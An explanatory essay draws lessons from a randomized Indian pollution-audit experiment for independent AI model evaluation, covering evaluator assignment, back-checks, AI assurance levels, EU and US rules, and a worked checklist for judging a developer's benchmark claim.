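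The experiment included all 473 plants that were eligible for an audit in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers randomly chose an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to accept.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
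- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so that the average stayed the same.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to take readings at plants under the old system, which showed how unreliable its audits were. For airborne particles, the auditors reported that 93% of readings met the legal limit and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as meeting the legal limit.

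The new system reduced false reports of this kind by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It also cut the average understatement of pollution levels by nearly 70%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms. Some false reporting remained under the new system: 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings at the same plants.

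About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings that met the standard barely changed, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The estimate depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap those readings, though they had reasons to think the readings were genuine.

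Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but they did not introduce it at random. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Back-checks do little good if a lenient auditor is still more likely to be rehired, and the fee has to cover the cost of a proper audit for random assignment to help much. Without back-checks, a plant could undo the effect of higher fees by secretly paying its auditor for a clean report.

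### What would carry over to AI

A central fund would be the easiest measure to adapt to AI. Developers could pay into it according to their revenue or computing power, and someone else could spend it. The fund would need to pay enough for thorough work, since a low fee in Gujarat encouraged auditors to skip measurements.

Random assignment is harder. The Gujarat experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, all qualified to do the same job. For some AI risks there may be only two or three competent evaluators, and one may already be working for the developer. An administrator could still choose at random among the qualified evaluators with no conflict of interest. In the earlier example of a strict and a lenient evaluator, random assignment would keep the strict evaluator's share of the work at half, whatever it reported.

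Assignment would also make evaluators easier to compare, because none of them could attract the safer models. But a useful comparison would take years. If five developers each release two models a year and two evaluators split them, one evaluator might report serious problems in three models and the other in one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Back-checks could work even better for AI than for factories. A chimney's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can save the exact version of a model that an evaluator tested, so a second team can repeat a random fifth of the tests on it. The second team would need the same access as the evaluator, so the developer would have to agree to surprise checks in advance. Repeating the tests could verify the evaluator's measurements, but not a judgment about whether the model might one day cause a catastrophe.

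Paying for accuracy has the same limitation. An administrator could get around this by occasionally giving evaluators a model with a planted fault and paying them more if they find it. This would only work if evaluators couldn't tell these models from ordinary ones. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which an employer secretly changes something and watches whether the inspector reports it.

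The Gujarat plants also had a reason to respond to honest reports. The regulator could cut off their water and electricity, and had done so to about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. Better AI evaluations might change developers' behavior much less if nothing happens after a bad report.

### How much an audit can establish

Even a well-chosen evaluator can learn only what its access allows. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence readers should place in an audit. The costs below are their rough estimates.

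| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor could detect | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Standard disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Careless safety work; cherry-picked test results | Accreditation, cooling-off periods, varied sources of income and published terms |
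| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Payment from someone other than the developer; an oversight body sees the full reports |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |

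At level 1, the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. From level 2 up, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and reads records of the company's decisions, so it could notice if the company had reported only favorable results. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all developers of advanced models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

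They also warn that a company can show an auditor its best-behaved model while running a riskier one elsewhere in the business. This is another kind of evaluator shopping, in which the company chooses what the auditor sees. They propose that auditors assess the whole company and, if it refuses access without good reason, assume that the missing information is unfavorable.

The independence rules become strict only at the upper levels. Under the two levels that Brundage and colleagues consider achievable soonest, a developer could still choose and pay its auditor. They propose limiting the harm with standard contract terms and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The nonprofit would be modeled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI and would gain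 from more demand for audits, so the amount of auditing it recommends deserves close scrutiny. However, its proposals on independence would restrict those same organizations.

### Who picks the evaluator under the law

As of December 2026, the main European and American rules for advanced models mostly leave the choice to the developer.

In the European Union, developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models could pose systemic risks commit to having qualified independent evaluators test them, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches for an evaluator and can't find one. Developers find and hire these evaluators themselves, but the AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. This power comes closest to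 the Gujarat system, although the Commission would use it for particular investigations and not for every launch.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies mainly on developers' own safety plans and disclosures.

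Some proposals would have the government license private verifiers. Under the original version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, the attorney general would approve private organizations to certify developers, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. Certification would be voluntary, and developers could choose among the approved organizations, so they could still look for the most lenient one.

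A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating leaked in October 2026. It would not require evaluators to be licensed. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would override some state laws. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its new session begins in January 2027 will lapse.

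Licensing would keep out evaluators that lack the skills or exist mainly to approve their clients' models. It would also discourage evaluators from hiding serious problems, since a regulator could withdraw their licenses for doing so. Developers, insurers and customers would no longer each have to judge whether an unfamiliar firm was competent.

Critics can reply that the field is too young for anyone to know what a license should require. Strict requirements could shut out small nonprofits and academics, who find many of the faults, and leave the work to a few large firms with close ties to developers. A license could also make a weak evaluation look more reliable than it is.

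The evidence from Gujarat partly supports both sides. Its auditors were already certified, and they still falsely reported 29% of readings, so licensing is unlikely to achieve much if developers still choose and pay the evaluator and nobody repeats its tests. Licensing combined with assignment and back-checks would at least provide a list of qualified evaluators to draw from. A law could require a license only for mandatory evaluations, so that anyone could still test released models without one.

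### A checklist for one reported result

Suppose Northlake announces that its new model solves 82% of the 500 tasks in a coding benchmark, against 78% for its main rival, and that an outside firm has confirmed the result. The table below lists questions a reader could ask, and its last column shows how each answer changes Northlake's estimated score.

| Question | Northlake's answer | Estimated score |
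|---|---|---|
| Who owns the test, and who has seen the tasks? | Northlake helped pay for it and saw 100 of the tasks. It scored 90% on those and 80% on the other 400. | 80% |
| How many variants did the developer try? | Ten. The winner was 3 points above their average, and about a third of the variation between them was chance. | 79% |
| Did every model run under the same conditions? | No. Northlake's model had two attempts at each task and the rival had one. The second attempt added 3 points. | 76% |
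| Which results are missing? | Northlake ran two other coding benchmarks and left out the one on which its rival led. | 76%, on this benchmark only |
| Who chose and paid the evaluator, and what did it check? | Northlake did. The firm reran the winning variant on the same 500 tasks. | 76% |
| Has a judge with no part in these choices tested the model? | Not yet. | 76% |

If the rival also scores 78% on the 400 tasks that Northlake had not seen, Northlake's 4-point lead becomes a 2-point deficit. Northlake's 76% is approximate because the adjustments overlap a little. With 400 tasks, the difference between the two scores also has a standard error of about 3 points, so the reader can't tell which model is better at coding.

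The outside firm's confirmation doesn't change this, because the firm used the same tasks and variant and also allowed two attempts. It showed only that Northlake had reported its score accurately. Someone other than Northlake could settle the question by giving both models one attempt at several thousand new tasks. If Northlake had declined to say how many variants it tried or how many attempts it allowed, the reader could not have made these corrections and should not have relied on the 4-point lead.
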